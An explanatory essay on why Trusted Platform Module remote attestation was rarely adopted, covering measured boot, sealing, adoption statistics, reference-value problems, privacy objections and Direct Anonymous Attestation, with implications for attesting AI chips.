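# Why remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules was rarely used, and what that implies for AI chips

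## How TPM remote attestation works and how little it was used

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware inside a larger chip, that holds cryptographic keys and records which software a computer started. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium formed in 2003, writes the specifications. Its members have included Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP. In October 2026, the TCG said that over two billion devices had a TPM.

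The TPM's most distinctive feature is remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to a distant party, the verifier, what software it has started. A company could use it to keep a laptop with a tampered bootloader off its network. Manufacturers shipped hundreds of millions of TPMs in the 2000s and 2010s, yet very few organisations ever used remote attestation. The usual explanations are weak demand, the difficulty of knowing which software a verifier should accept, or a dispute over privacy and the costly identity system that came out of it. The reason matters for compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it, because some proposals would have AI chips attest to regulators or treaty partners in much the same way.

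### From power-on to quote

An infected computer can lie about what it is running, so a verifier learns little by asking the operating system. TPM attestation gets around this by recording each program before it runs. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, a study of how operating systems use the chip, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. When the machine powers on, a small piece of firmware that everyone has to take on trust hashes itself and sends the result to the TPM. A hash of this kind is a *measurement*.
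2. The firmware hashes the bootloader, sends that measurement to the TPM, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and so on up the chain.
3. The TPM folds each measurement into one of its 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which start at zero. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* one, by the rule new value = H(old value || measurement), where H is a cryptographic hash function and || means joining two strings end to end.
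4. The TPM has too little memory to keep every measurement, so the computer itself keeps an *event log* that lists them one by one.
5. A verifier who wants proof sends a fresh random number and names the PCRs it wants to see.
6. The TPM returns a *quote*: the PCR values together with the random number, signed with an attestation key that never leaves the chip in usable form. Because the number is fresh, the machine cannot pass off a quote it saved last week.
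7. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM. It replays the event log through the extend rule to see whether the log produces the PCR values in the quote. Then it compares the log's entries with its *reference values*, the measurements it accepts as good, and decides whether to trust the machine.

To see why the extend rule matters, suppose a machine has two boot components, a bootloader with measurement 42 and a kernel with measurement 17. The PCR starts at 0. In place of a real hash function, each extend operation multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

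| What the machine measured | PCR after the first step | PCR after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (42), then kernel (17) | 42 | 49 |
| Altered bootloader (43), then kernel (17) | 43 | 59 |
| Kernel (17), then bootloader (42) | 17 | 18 |

A verifier who expects 49 notices both the altered bootloader and the change of order. The altered bootloader cannot hide its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. It could, however, report a false measurement for the kernel. If it reports 7 instead of 17, the PCR goes from 43 back to 49. Anyone can find that 7 by simple arithmetic under the toy rule, but with a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find a measurement that gives the register a chosen value. The bootloader could also rewrite the event log, which is stored in ordinary memory, but then the log would no longer reproduce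 the values that the TPM signed.

The TPM records measurements but does not stop bad software from running. A replay shows that the log matches the quote, but it cannot show that every component measured the next one. Lacko and Švenda found that Linux systems built on systemd, the software that manages startup on most distributions, measured some of their services inconsistently. An owner with physical access can sometimes forge the measurements. In *Challenges for Trusted Computing*, Balfe, Gallery and colleagues (2008) pointed to a fairly unsophisticated hardware attack that resets the PCRs without restarting the machine, which lets the owner fill them with whatever measurements the verifier expects.

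### Sealing is a different use of the same registers

Most uses of TPMs involve no verifier. The best-known use is disk encryption, which relies on sealing. The TPM encrypts a secret, ties it to a set of PCR values, and later releases it only if the PCRs hold those values.

BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption for Windows, works this way. According to the US National Security Agency's guide *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), BitLocker encrypts the disk key with another key that is unique to the computer's TPM. By default, the TPM releases the disk key only if the firmware, the bootloader and a few other items match their earlier state. A thief therefore can't get the key from the TPM by moving the disk to another computer, which has a different TPM, or by booting the same computer with an altered bootloader, which changes the PCR values. Harmless changes also break the match.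 For example, after a computer boots into recovery mode, BitLocker has to ask the user for a recovery key, according to *A short introduction to TPMs* by the Linux developer Matthew Garrett.

Sealing requires much less than attestation. The TPM compares the machine's current state only with that same machine's earlier state, so nobody has to define what a good state looks like for machines in general, and no outside party has to verify that the TPM is genuine. If the states don't match for a harmless reason, the user can enter the recovery key and continue.

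Many TPM projects did not need the PCRs either. The showcase project of the early 2010s was at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which planned to move 150,000 users to the chip. IT World Canada reported that PwC wanted to store employees' private keys where malware could not copy them. *Securing Data & Systems with Trusted Computing* (Berger 2010), a slide deck for the TCG, presented a similar project at the cash-machine maker Diebold, which used TPMs to give each machine a certificate that was hard to fake. Statistics on "TPM use" count such projects together with attestation.

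### How many chips, and how many in use

TPM shipments grew quickly. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Q&A* (2005) reported more than 15 million PCs. Berger estimated 350 million PCs for 2010, plus 200 million embedded and networking devices with some kind of TCG technology. Wilson (2011), reporting from an NSA conference that September, gave a figure of more than 500 million PCs, and by 2016 Loutfi and Jøsang's *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* gave one billion devices. These are mostly industry estimates, and although the order of magnitude seems right, they are not fully consistent. Route Fifty (2013), for instance, reported only about 600 million across all kinds of device.

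Figures for use are far worse. The one people tend to repeat comes from an undated article in Dark Reading, a security news site, which put shipments at well over 300 million machines. In it, Steven Sprague, chief executive of Wave Systems, said the industry consensus was that owners were using no more than 1 to 2 percent of the chips. The article is probably from early 2011. It places a researcher's successful attack on an Infineon TPM in the previous year, and Pirker and Haas's *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support* dates that attack to 2010. It also describes PwC as starting on 30,000 machines, and Wilson puts the firm at 85,000 by September.

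Sprague's estimate deserves some suspicion, because Wave Systems sold software for managing TPMs and its sales pitch was that customers had already paid for a huge number of chips they weren't using. Dark Reading also noted that there was no real way to count the TPMs that people had turned on. The estimate covers any use of the chip. If it is right, roughly 3 to 6 million of 300 million TPMs were active. Most of those were presumably used for disk encryption and key storage, which leaves very few for attestation.

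Other observers gave the same impression without numbers. KuppingerCole's *TPM why is this technology so rarely used* said that few users had even switched on BitLocker. iTnews' *Trusted Platform Module woes*, a reprinted magazine article, quoted Neil Kittleson, who managed the NSA's trusted computing portfolio, as saying that TPMs were in use on a "miniscule" number of the devices across the defence network his agency supported.

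Nobody seems to have published figures on how widely TPM attestation is used. The closest recent survey, by the market research firm IDC (2025), found that 75 percent of 600 organisations were using confidential computing, including 57 percent that were still piloting it. Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can attest to the code inside them, so the survey is weak evidence about TPM use.

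The remaining evidence is the judgement of people who worked on the technology. Garrett wrote in 2013 that there was no workable general-purpose remote attestation, though he knew of niche uses, such as cloud operators who checked that a server was in a known good state before giving it jobs. Loutfi and Jøsang wrote in 2016 that attestation "has not taken off as expected". In 2024 the NSA could still find no finished product that combined the pieces. These judgements are weaker evidence than a count, but they agree, and they come from people with quite different interests in the matter.

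### The case for weak demand

The simplest explanation is that customers did not want what the TPM offered, or not enough to go to any trouble for it. People who held this view gave several reasons, which Dark Reading collected.

Sprague thought that buyers did not know they had the chip. He said that nine times out of ten, his sales staff had to start by telling the heads of IT and security that their machines already had a TPM. If he was right, the problem would fade as more buyers learned about the chip.

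John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought trusted computing, with its focus on "user lockdown", was badly out of date. Attestation suits an employer that owns the computers and decides what runs on them, but by 2011 staff were increasingly choosing their own devices and applications.

Adrian Lane of the consultancy Securosis argued that dedicated hardware, though harder to break, cost more, took more managing and aged quickly. On this view, a company could avoid the problem that attestation solved by running its employees' desktops on central servers, where it could patch them and keep clean copies of every system image.

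TPMs were also a nuisance to switch on. In 2005 the TCG recommended that vendors ship them so that users had to choose to activate them, partly to protect privacy. The NSA complained about the results in *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, a white paper published by the TCG. Several major vendors shipped the chip turned off, and the default varied even between product lines from the same vendor, which discouraged software developers from relying on it.

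Users had to activate the TPM in the BIOS, the settings built into the computer's firmware. Chris Hallum of Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Solving the TPM Uptake Challenge*, that Windows 7 users had to enable the TPM, reboot, and then accept changes on a pre-boot screen to a module they had never heard of. Many people pressed "cancel". Activation was even harder for companies with thousands of laptops, because the TPM specification offered no standard way to do it remotely. Firms like Wave Systems sold tools for remote activation.

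### Informed buyers held back too

These reasons largely explain why a typical company in 2011 left its TPMs unused. They are a much weaker explanation for organisations that knew about the chip, wanted it and had the staff to make it work.

Sprague's argument that TPMs went unused because people were unaware of them was weak even at the time. When only about 100 million computers had TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* reported that a number of Fortune 1000 companies and government agencies, including the Department of Defense, were explicitly demanding one in every new computer. Many still did nothing with it. The same paper suggested that IT managers knew of the chip but didn't know what to do with it.

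PwC is a useful test of the other practical reasons, because it knew about the chip, got past the BIOS problem with Wave's tools, and found the TPM cheap. eWeek's *Trusted Computing Fortifies Cyber-Defenses* (2011) quoted a PwC manager who said that smartcards would have cost twice as much and USB tokens three times as much. (This does not really answer Lane, who was comparing the TPM with centrally run desktops.) PwC had working, activated TPMs on tens of thousands of machines and the project it built on them was key storage, so switching on the chips, though necessary for attestation, was evidently far from sufficient.

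The later history of Windows supports this. Windows 8 let administrators enable a TPM remotely without a reboot, and Windows 11 has required one since 2021. These changes removed most of the nuisance for ordinary PCs. Yet Pirker and Haas found in 2024 that few applications used the chip, and in 2026 the TCG named BitLocker and Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, as the TPM's main uses.

The NSA's experience is the hardest to explain by weak demand. The agency sponsored conferences on trusted computing and built the technology into its own High Assurance Platform programme. Kittleson called attestation the most important feature of the TPM, and NSA researchers had demonstrated a network refusing a connection from an infected device that failed attestation. The agency also had a customer with strong reasons to care and direct control over its own computers, so Pescatore's point about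 staff choosing their devices hardly applies. Yet Wilson reported that when a speaker at the NSA's 2011 conference asked a room full of implementers and enthusiasts to stand up if they believed the technology was ready to deploy, nobody stood. Kittleson admitted to "a bit of fatigue" after six years of the programme.

Official orders did little to spread remote attestation. Since March 2014 a Department of Defense instruction has directed its components to buy computers with TPMs, but the NSA's 2024 guide explains that buying the chip is enough to comply. Separate security rules require TPMs to protect user credentials on many machines, as well as disk encryption, which a TPM can support. Attestation remains a hope for the future. The NSA's stated reasons are mostly practical rather than a lack of interest. Some uses might make devices unavailable to missions that need them, and no finished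 product combined TPM identities and quotes with information on which measurements to trust. The NSA's own open-source project could assemble integrity reports for a remote verifier but could not decide by itself whether to let a machine onto the network.

Weak demand probably explains part of why vendors did not build such a product. Leendert VanDoorn of AMD told Infosecurity Magazine that adoption needed applications to exist first, and vendors had little reason to write applications for a chip that most owners left switched off. But by 2024 a buyer as large as the US military had been asking for TPMs for well over a decade, and the missing pieces were still not available. The difficulty of using attestation may have contributed to low demand as much as low demand contributed to its neglect.

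## The explanation that no one could say which measurements were good

A buyer who wanted attestation still needed a list of reference values for its machines, and several of the people who tried to build attestation systems think this requirement stalled the technology. A hash identifies an exact version of a piece of software. Changing one line of a kernel produces a completely different hash, whether a vendor made the change to close a security hole or an attacker made it to open one. In both cases the verifier receives a hash that isn't on its list, and the hash doesn't show whether the change was a patch or an attack.

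### Counting the acceptable values

Ryan Hurst, an engineer who has deployed measured boot more than once, shows how fast the list can grow in Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (April 2026). Suppose a company owns one model of server, and its fleet includes 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial RAM disks (temporary file systems that Linux loads while it starts). Any of these can occur with any of the others, so the number of valid combinations of PCR values is

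3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72.

With five hardware models, the number is 360, and one more kernel adds 90. Boot parameters, the options an administrator passes to the kernel, make the number effectively unbounded.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because they count whole machines. A verifier that reads the event log can check each component separately, so it needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 reference values for the one model. If the five models have their own firmware but share everything else, it needs 15 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24, and a new kernel adds one value. A list of 24 values is manageable, but on real computers it is hard to find out whether each value is good, for several reasons.

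One source of variation is the order of installation. Balfe and colleagues warned that applying the same patches in a different order can leave an application in a different state, with a different hash. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) gives an example. Linux lists its user accounts in a text file, and some packages add an account when installed. Two machines with the same packages can therefore have the same lines in a different order. Five such packages allow up to 5! = 120 versions of the file, all harmless. The event log can't show that only the order differs, because it has a single entry for the whole file.

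The boot process also varies. Drivers may start in a different order on two boots of the same machine, which changes the final PCR values even though nothing else has changed. According to Hurst, the TCG's own specification says that for operating system boot code "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value". A verifier with the event log can handle this because it can look up each entry regardless of order.

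Firmware measurements are even harder to judge, because the log often contains little information about them. For a block of firmware code, the entry may give only a memory address and a size. Hurst reports that Intel discloses the methods behind some of its boot measurements only under a non-disclosure agreement, and that Dell adds configuration data to one PCR in a format it has not documented. An attacker can also relabel an entry, and replaying the log will still produce the matching PCR value, because the PCR covers each item's hash but not its label.

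### What the experiments found

Taking the measurements added little overhead. In the TCG's original design, the chain of measurements stopped at the bootloader. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM extended it to applications in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004). They modified the Linux kernel to hash every program, shared library and kernel module before it ran, add the hash to a list in memory, and extend a PCR with it. The lists were surprisingly short, with about 250 measurements on a typical web server and 500 to 600 on a desktop after about a week. In more than 99.9 percent of cases, the kernel had already measured the file and detected no change since, so the check took less than a tenth of a microsecond.

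The IBM researchers also tested whether the list would expose an intruder. They measured a clean machine, attacked it with a well-known Linux rootkit (tools that hide an intruder's presence), and measured it again. The second list had a new hash for the system's logging program, which the rootkit had replaced.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers had just measured the clean logging program on the same machine and knew that nobody had updated it. A legitimate new version would have produced the same kind of entry. Sailer and colleagues acknowledged that an unknown hash could come from a new version, an unfamiliar program or tampering, and wrote that the verifier needed a policy for classifying it. They suggested adding the hashes of updates to a database as each update came out, but did not measure how much work that would be.

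Steffen's *The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture and TPM-Based Network Endpoint Assessment* describes a later test of the IBM design, which by then was part of the standard Linux kernel. The test used strongSwan, an open-source program for virtual private networks (VPNs) that could check a computer before letting it onto a company network. In a trial login in July 2012, a machine running Ubuntu Linux sent 1,247 file measurements and a TPM quote. The server matched 1,177 of the measurements to its reference values. It had no entry for the other 70, which were not of system files, and none of the measurements contradicted an entry. The decision took less than 20 seconds.

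The reference database held about 10,000 files for each version of each Linux distribution. A script could fill it from a machine known to be clean, but the distributions issued patches every other day or so, and Steffen's system rebuilt the database from scratch each time. The system moved computers that lacked the latest patches to an isolated network until they installed them, which had the benefit of enforcing patching. Presumably it would also have shut out anyone who installed a patch before the server had rebuilt the database.

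Steffen avoided two of the harder problems. The server ignored the 70 unknown files, so it could also have ignored a malicious program with an unfamiliar name. It recorded each machine's firmware values in a learning phase and compared them with the values at later logins. This method needs no help from the manufacturer, but it assumes that the machine was clean when the administrator enrolled it.

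Attestation can be difficult even on servers, which run fewer programs than desktops. *On the Feasibility of Remote Attestation for Web Services* (Lyle and Martin, 2009) examined attestation for services that programs call over the internet. *Engineering Attestable Services* (Lyle and Martin, 2010) argued that the complex middleware behind such services made attestation difficult and left more openings for attack. It proposed putting the middleware on an untrusted machine and the sensitive work on a second machine with as little software as possible, so that the verifier had less to check.

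Ozga and colleagues tried instead to make updates recognisable. They built a proxy between a computer and the repository it downloads software from, which signs every file in each package before passing the package on. The computer's measurement list then includes the signatures, so the verifier needs one public key rather than a list of hashes.

Most packages in Alpine Linux, a small distribution popular for security work, only needed signing. About 2.4 percent contained installation scripts, and most of those scripts changed the system's configuration, usually by creating user accounts, in ways that a verifier would treat as tampering. The researchers solved the ordering problem by rewriting the scripts so that each one created every account that any package in the repository might need, always in the same order. The resulting file was identical on every machine, so the proxy could sign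 it in advance.

The method worked for 99.76 percent of roughly 11,600 packages. It failed for 28, including a webmail program that generates a random key when someone installs it. Preparing the whole repository took about 30 minutes, or 13 if the proxy already had the packages. These results are good evidence that the problem of software churn can be solved for an operating system, at least a small one whose packages are all public. The prototype did not handle the package formats of Debian or Red Hat, and the method does not address firmware.

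### Giving the list to someone else

The signing proxy is one of several schemes that free the verifier from keeping a list of hashes. Each scheme still needs someone to judge the software, and most objections are about whether that party can do it or would want to.

In property-based attestation, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has some desirable property. The verifier checks the certificate and doesn't need to know which software is running. Balfe and colleagues objected that the third party then faces all the original problems. A patched program may no longer have the property, so someone has to repeat a possibly expensive evaluation after each patch. They also worried that only well-funded organisations could afford evaluations, which would push out less common systems. But they saw an advantage in having a few well-resourced experts do this work instead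 of every verifier.

Huh, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Achieving Attestation with Less Effort*, wanted users to decide which measurements were good. Their example was a bank that checks its customers' computers. They argued that no bank would pay to track every acceptable mix of operating system, version and security software. A bank could instead require one approved configuration, but it might lose customers. South Korean banks had done something similar by requiring security plugins that worked only in Internet Explorer, which tied their customers to Windows.

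Under their scheme, each customer chooses a list of acceptable software, or takes one from a company such as an antivirus vendor. A small trusted program on the computer compares the PCRs with that list and reports the result, so the bank needs reference values only for the small program. However, a customer who chooses an outdated operating system still passes. The bank can add conditions, such as requiring automatic updates or a kernel it trusts, but the stricter conditions bring back some of the maintenance and lock-in. Huh and colleagues presented the design as a compromise and did not report a trial.

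Large verifiers have mostly settled on event-log policies, which are rules about the log's entries, for example that Secure Boot is on and that the kernel is signed with an approved key. A kernel update passes without a new reference value as long as the vendor signed it. Hurst lists the attestation services of Intel, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as working this way. Hurst also quotes the documentation of Keylime, an open-source attestation framework, in which exact PCR matching is described as "only useful when the boot chain does not change often". However, someone has to write rules for each manufacturer's log, including the undocumented parts.

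A signed baseline is simpler. The verifier accepts any set of PCR values signed with a trusted key, and the security team signs a new set after each update. The verifier no longer has to track updates, but the team still has to decide what to sign, and anyone who steals the key can approve any values. Ozga and colleagues cite past leaks of major Linux distributions' package-signing keys that affected millions of users, and they kept their own proxy's key inside a trusted execution environment for that reason.

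The most direct remedy is for whoever makes the software to publish its measurements. A manufacturer knows what it shipped, so it could sign a file of reference values and release it with each update. Standards for this exist:

- The TCG has a format for such files, the Reference Integrity Manifest.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has developed a compact format called CoRIM.
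- Another IETF document, RFC 9683, covers routers and other network devices with TPMs. It says that software suppliers must make signed reference values available.

The "must" in RFC 9683 binds only suppliers that choose to follow the document. Hurst reported in April 2026 that most manufacturers did not publish the measurements it calls for, that no public database of good TPM measurements had ever existed, and that neither firmware makers nor Linux vendors were releasing signed values at scale. Google does publish a log of the factory images for its Pixel phones, which suggests that the obstacle is not technical. Hurst thinks this is a problem of coordination and incentives, and that server makers could solve it the way browser makers and certificate authorities cleaned up web certificates.

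Linux distributions have had similar trouble with signatures. Ozga and colleagues report that several proposals to sign individual files failed to win enough support from the communities that maintain the packages. They therefore built a proxy that didn't need anyone's permission.

Weak demand probably explains some of the vendors' silence, since a manufacturer gains little by publishing measurements that hardly any customer checks.

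### Where one party controls the software

If missing reference values were the main obstacle, attestation should be more common where a single organisation decides what its machines run, because that organisation can measure a clean machine to get its own reference values.

Company laptops are the obvious test of the prediction, and they fit it badly. An employer that issues the laptops can do roughly what Steffen did. The identity problem is also mild, since nobody expects to be anonymous on an employer's network and, as Steffen noted, an administrator can register each machine's attestation key. strongSwan offered all of this as free software in 2012, yet Loutfi and Jøsang judged four years later that attestation had not caught on.

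So the lack of reference values cannot have made attestation impossible for employers, but it could have made it too burdensome. Someone has to rebuild the list every couple of days, and a mistake locks employees out of the network. A company might reasonably decide that catching the occasional tampered laptop doesn't justify the trouble.

Attestation suits managed servers better than laptops, because servers are more uniform and their operator controls when they update. Hurst, who says he has built some of these databases himself, reports that every organisation using TPM attestation at scale builds its own database of reference values from "golden images", master copies that it knows to be clean. This is consistent with Garrett's remark about cloud operators. Attestation does work for these organisations, but it seems to take a dedicated team, and each organisation repeats work that the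 others have already done.

Control of the machines seems to matter more than whether they are servers. *Managing application whitelists in trusted distributed systems* (2011) considers computational grids, in which several organisations pool their machines and run one another's jobs. If each organisation keeps its own list of acceptable software, the lists conflict, and many useful services look untrustworthy to users elsewhere on the grid.

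The easiest case is an enclave, a trusted execution environment that runs one program in isolation, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the machine. Balfe and colleagues expected in 2008 that this kind of isolation would simplify attestation. With Intel's SGX or Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the same image always produces the same measurement, and Hurst considers enclaves the only setting where matching exact values is practical. An update still changes the measurement, but the verifier has to replace only one expected value.

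The Alpine Linux proxy was built to make it feasible to attest an operating system with thousands of packages. But the proxy itself was only about 3,300 lines of code in an SGX enclave, and a customer could routinely check its attestation before trusting it.

An outsider cannot tell from a stable measurement whether the program is safe. The organisation that built the image knows what is in it, but anyone else has to trust the builder, or inspect the source code and compile it to check that it produces the same hash.

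Attestation was most practical in enclaves, workable on managed servers, rare on company laptops and almost unknown on the public's computers. One would expect this order if reference values were the obstacle. But demand probably follows much the same order, so it could also explain the pattern. People use enclaves largely because they are running sensitive work on somebody else's hardware, which gives them a strong reason to want proof.

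The US military's experience separates the two causes better, because the NSA wanted attestation and still said that information on which measurements to trust was among the things missing. This is probably the best evidence for this explanation. But a buyer that large could have tried to buy only products that came with published measurements as well as the chip.

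## The explanation that privacy fears and the identity system stopped it

Even with a perfect list of reference values, a verifier has to know that a real TPM signed the quote. The obvious proof is the endorsement key, which is unique to each chip, but a computer that showed everyone the same key would be easy to track. Critics raised this problem, and the broader question of who controls a PC, while the chips were still new. The TCG responded with an elaborate system for proving that a TPM is genuine without identifying it. The controversy may have discouraged people from using attestation, or the identity system may have been too cumbersome for anyone to run.

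### What the critics objected to

The main objection was about control. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, argued that the TCG's design would give ultimate control of a PC to whoever wrote its software. Disney, for example, could send a film only to machines that attested to running an approved player, and could dictate what that player allowed. Anderson expected software lock-in to matter more than control over films. A law firm holding protected documents from a thousand clients would need every client's permission to switch to a rival word processor, so Microsoft could raise its prices.

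Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" and warned in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) that people might become unable to run free operating systems at all.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the most precise objection to attestation itself. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, pointed out that websites could not reliably identify a visitor's software, which usually benefited the visitor. For example, some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to impersonate it. Attestation would prevent this, because it would reveal a changed browser whether a virus had altered it or the owner had replaced it on purpose.

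Schoen proposed a fix called Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the computer tell it to attest to whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a verifier would still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge. But attestation could no longer prevent cheating in online games, or let anyone trust a computer whose owner they distrusted. Schoen thought the fix was worth losing these uses. Many of the TCG's members presumably disagreed, and TPMs have no such feature.

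People had worried about tracking before, when Intel put a unique serial number in its Pentium III processor. By Anderson's account, the public reaction made Intel pause and set up the consortium that became the TCG.

The TCG's main reply was that attestation was voluntary, since owners could switch off the TPM or decline to attest. In 2005 it published a set of principles, which Schneier quoted at length in *Trusted Computing Best Practices*. Under these principles, participation had to be opt-in, owners should control what their machines reported, and "coercion" to make people use a TPM was inappropriate.

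Schoen and Anderson had already countered that a right to refuse is worth little if your bank won't deal with you when you use it. European data protection authorities had similar doubts. The Article 29 Working Party's *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) noted that in a company the employer owns the machine and makes the decisions, and warned that TPMs could become a practical necessity for everyone else.

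Schneier, a security writer, thought the principles were basically good but noted that compliance was voluntary. He also accused Microsoft of stalling the principles so that they would not apply to its next version of Windows. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) published a similar assessment that praised the principles as balanced but predicted that some of the proposed solutions would not prevent the problems.

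### Privacy CAs and missing certificates

The TCG's first technical answer dealt only with tracking. It relied on a trusted third party called a Privacy CA:

1. The TPM generates a new attestation key and sends the public half to the Privacy CA.
2. The Privacy CA checks that the request comes from a TPM with a valid endorsement key, and issues a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The TPM signs quotes with the attestation key. The verifier sees the certificate but not the endorsement key.

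A user can have a different attestation key for every website so that the websites can't tell the keys belong to the same person, but the Privacy CA can link all of them. If it keeps records and shares or leaks them, the user is no longer anonymous. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), Camenisch also wrote that a Privacy CA would have to be online for every transaction and yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. He thought it unclear who would offer such a service.

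Apparently nobody ran a public, trusted Privacy CA. Garrett knew of none in 2013 and was not surprised, given the liability. Someone who broke into one could forge attestations for any machine and find out which websites each user visited.

The liability was also hard to estimate. A Privacy CA relies on the TPM's manufacturer, the computer's manufacturer and a testing laboratory, each of which is supposed to certify part of the machine. Certificate authorities normally publish policies that limit what they owe if a certificate is wrong. Balfe and colleagues knew of no such policies for trusted computing in 2008.

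Many of the certificates did not exist either. An endorsement certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a key belongs to a genuine TPM. Without one, a verifier can't distinguish a TPM from a program that makes up a key and signs arbitrary PCR values. In 2008, only Infineon's TPMs came with an endorsement certificate, and by 2013 Garrett could add only recent chips from STMicro. A platform certificate states that the TPM is correctly built into a suitable computer, and in 2008 Balfe and colleagues knew of no available machine that had one.

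Revoking compromised TPMs would have been a further burden. If an attacker extracts a TPM's keys, software can imitate that TPM perfectly, so every authority that has certified one of its keys must be told. One warning sign is too many certificate requests from a single TPM, but authorities might disagree about the limit. Revoking a TPM by mistake could cut off an honest owner, who might sue. Balfe and colleagues thought authorities might therefore be reluctant to announce their suspicions.

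Even a genuine, certified TPM might be in a different computer from the one being checked. In a November 2016 post on his blog, mjg59, Garrett described how an infected machine can forward the verifier's request to a clean machine, or to a spare TPM plugged into it, and pass back the answer. The signature and the PCR values are correct, but they don't describe the infected machine.

The remedy is to tie the connection to the TPM. Garrett wrote a rough implementation for Tor, a network that hides where its users and services are. A hidden service has an address derived from its key. If the TPM generates that key, it can prove that the same chip holds the attestation key, so a visitor knows that the quote came from the machine running the service. This works for a service with a stable identity, but a website that wants quotes from anonymous visitors has much less to tie those quotes to.

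### How Direct Anonymous Attestation works

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust a third party with users' privacy. The TCG adopted it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks the endorsement key once, and after that even the issuer can't recognise the TPM when it attests.

Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, gives the full scheme. In simplified form, with x^y meaning x to the power y:

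1. The issuer publishes a large number n, whose two prime factors it keeps secret, and three more numbers R, S and Z.
2. The TPM picks a secret f and a random number a. It sends the issuer U = R^f × S^a mod n, in which the random a hides f.
3. The issuer checks that U came from a TPM with a valid endorsement key. It picks a prime e and a random number b, and returns them with A = (Z / (U × S^b))^(1/e) mod n. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute this root without the factors of n.
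4. With v = a + b, the TPM and its computer now hold numbers for which A^e × R^f × S^v = Z mod n. Together, A, e and v are the issuer's signature on f, a secret that the issuer has never seen.
5. To convince a verifier, they prove that they know such numbers without revealing f, e or v. They also disguise A with a fresh random number each time, because the issuer would recognise the original.

The TPM also sends the verifier a pseudonym, N = ζ^f, and proves that the f in N is the same f that the issuer signed. The base ζ can be random or specific to the verifier. Suppose a bank always uses ζ = 2 and a shop always ζ = 3, with all arithmetic modulo 23.

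| TPM's secret | Pseudonym at the bank | Pseudonym at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| f = 7 | 13 | 2 |
| f = 6 | 18 | 16 |

The bank sees 13 whenever the first computer returns, so it can link the visits. If the bank and the shop compare records, nobody knows a feasible way for them to tell that 13 and 2 come from the same f when the numbers are of realistic size. But if someone extracts f = 7 from the chip and publishes it, the bank can calculate 2^7 mod 23 = 13 and reject that pseudonym.

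The proof is *zero-knowledge*, which means the verifier learns only that the claim is true. To show the bank that it knows the f for which 2^f mod 23 is 13, the TPM picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16. The bank replies with a random challenge, say 3. The TPM answers 4 − 3 × 7 = −17, which it can send as 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The bank then confirms that 2^5 × 13^3 mod 23 is 16, the number the TPM sent first.

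The random 4 hides f in the answer. An impostor might guess the challenge and prepare an answer, but anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same 16 could calculate f from the answers. DAA proves knowledge of f, e and v together in a similar way. The challenge comes from a hash that can include a new attestation key, so the proof also serves as a certificate for that key.

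If ζ is random at each visit, nobody can link the visits, but the verifier also can't tell that one stolen f is being used to attest for thousands of machines unless someone publishes that f. If ζ is fixed, the verifier can count the visits made with each f, but it can also profile honest users. Camenisch pointed out that in this respect DAA with a fixed ζ gives less privacy than an honest Privacy CA, which can issue a new certificate for every transaction. A verifier could compromise by changing ζ daily, for example.

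### What it cost, and what became of it

DAA required a lot of computation for a cheap chip, so its designers split the work. The TPM does the calculations that involve f, and the computer around it does most of the rest, including disguising A. This is reasonable, since a compromised computer could reveal its user's identity anyway, but it makes the protocol more complicated. To save code inside the TPM, the designers also accepted that an issuer could safely enrol only a small number of TPMs at once, perhaps 20 to 30.

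Anonymity also made revocation harder. If an attacker steals an endorsement key, a Privacy CA can look up the certificates it issued to that TPM, but DAA is designed so that the issuer can't. Verifiers can block a stolen f only once they know it, and an attacker has good reason to keep it secret.

TPM 2.0 replaced the original mathematics with an elliptic-curve version, usually called ECDAA, which has smaller keys and signatures. Casey, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild*, tried it for messages between vehicles, using an Infineon TPM and an in-vehicle computer. The speed was tolerable for occasional use. Enrolment took about 0.8 seconds plus the issuer's time, and creating and certifying a new pseudonymous key took about 0.4 seconds.

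Their main difficulties were elsewhere:

- The documentation ran to more than 1,600 pages.
- Different revisions of TPM 2.0 produced different ECDAA signatures, which the software had to accommodate.
- Few cryptographic libraries supported the "exotic" mathematics.
- The standard curve offered about 85 bits of security instead of the intended 128. TPMs did not implement the stronger curve in the standards.
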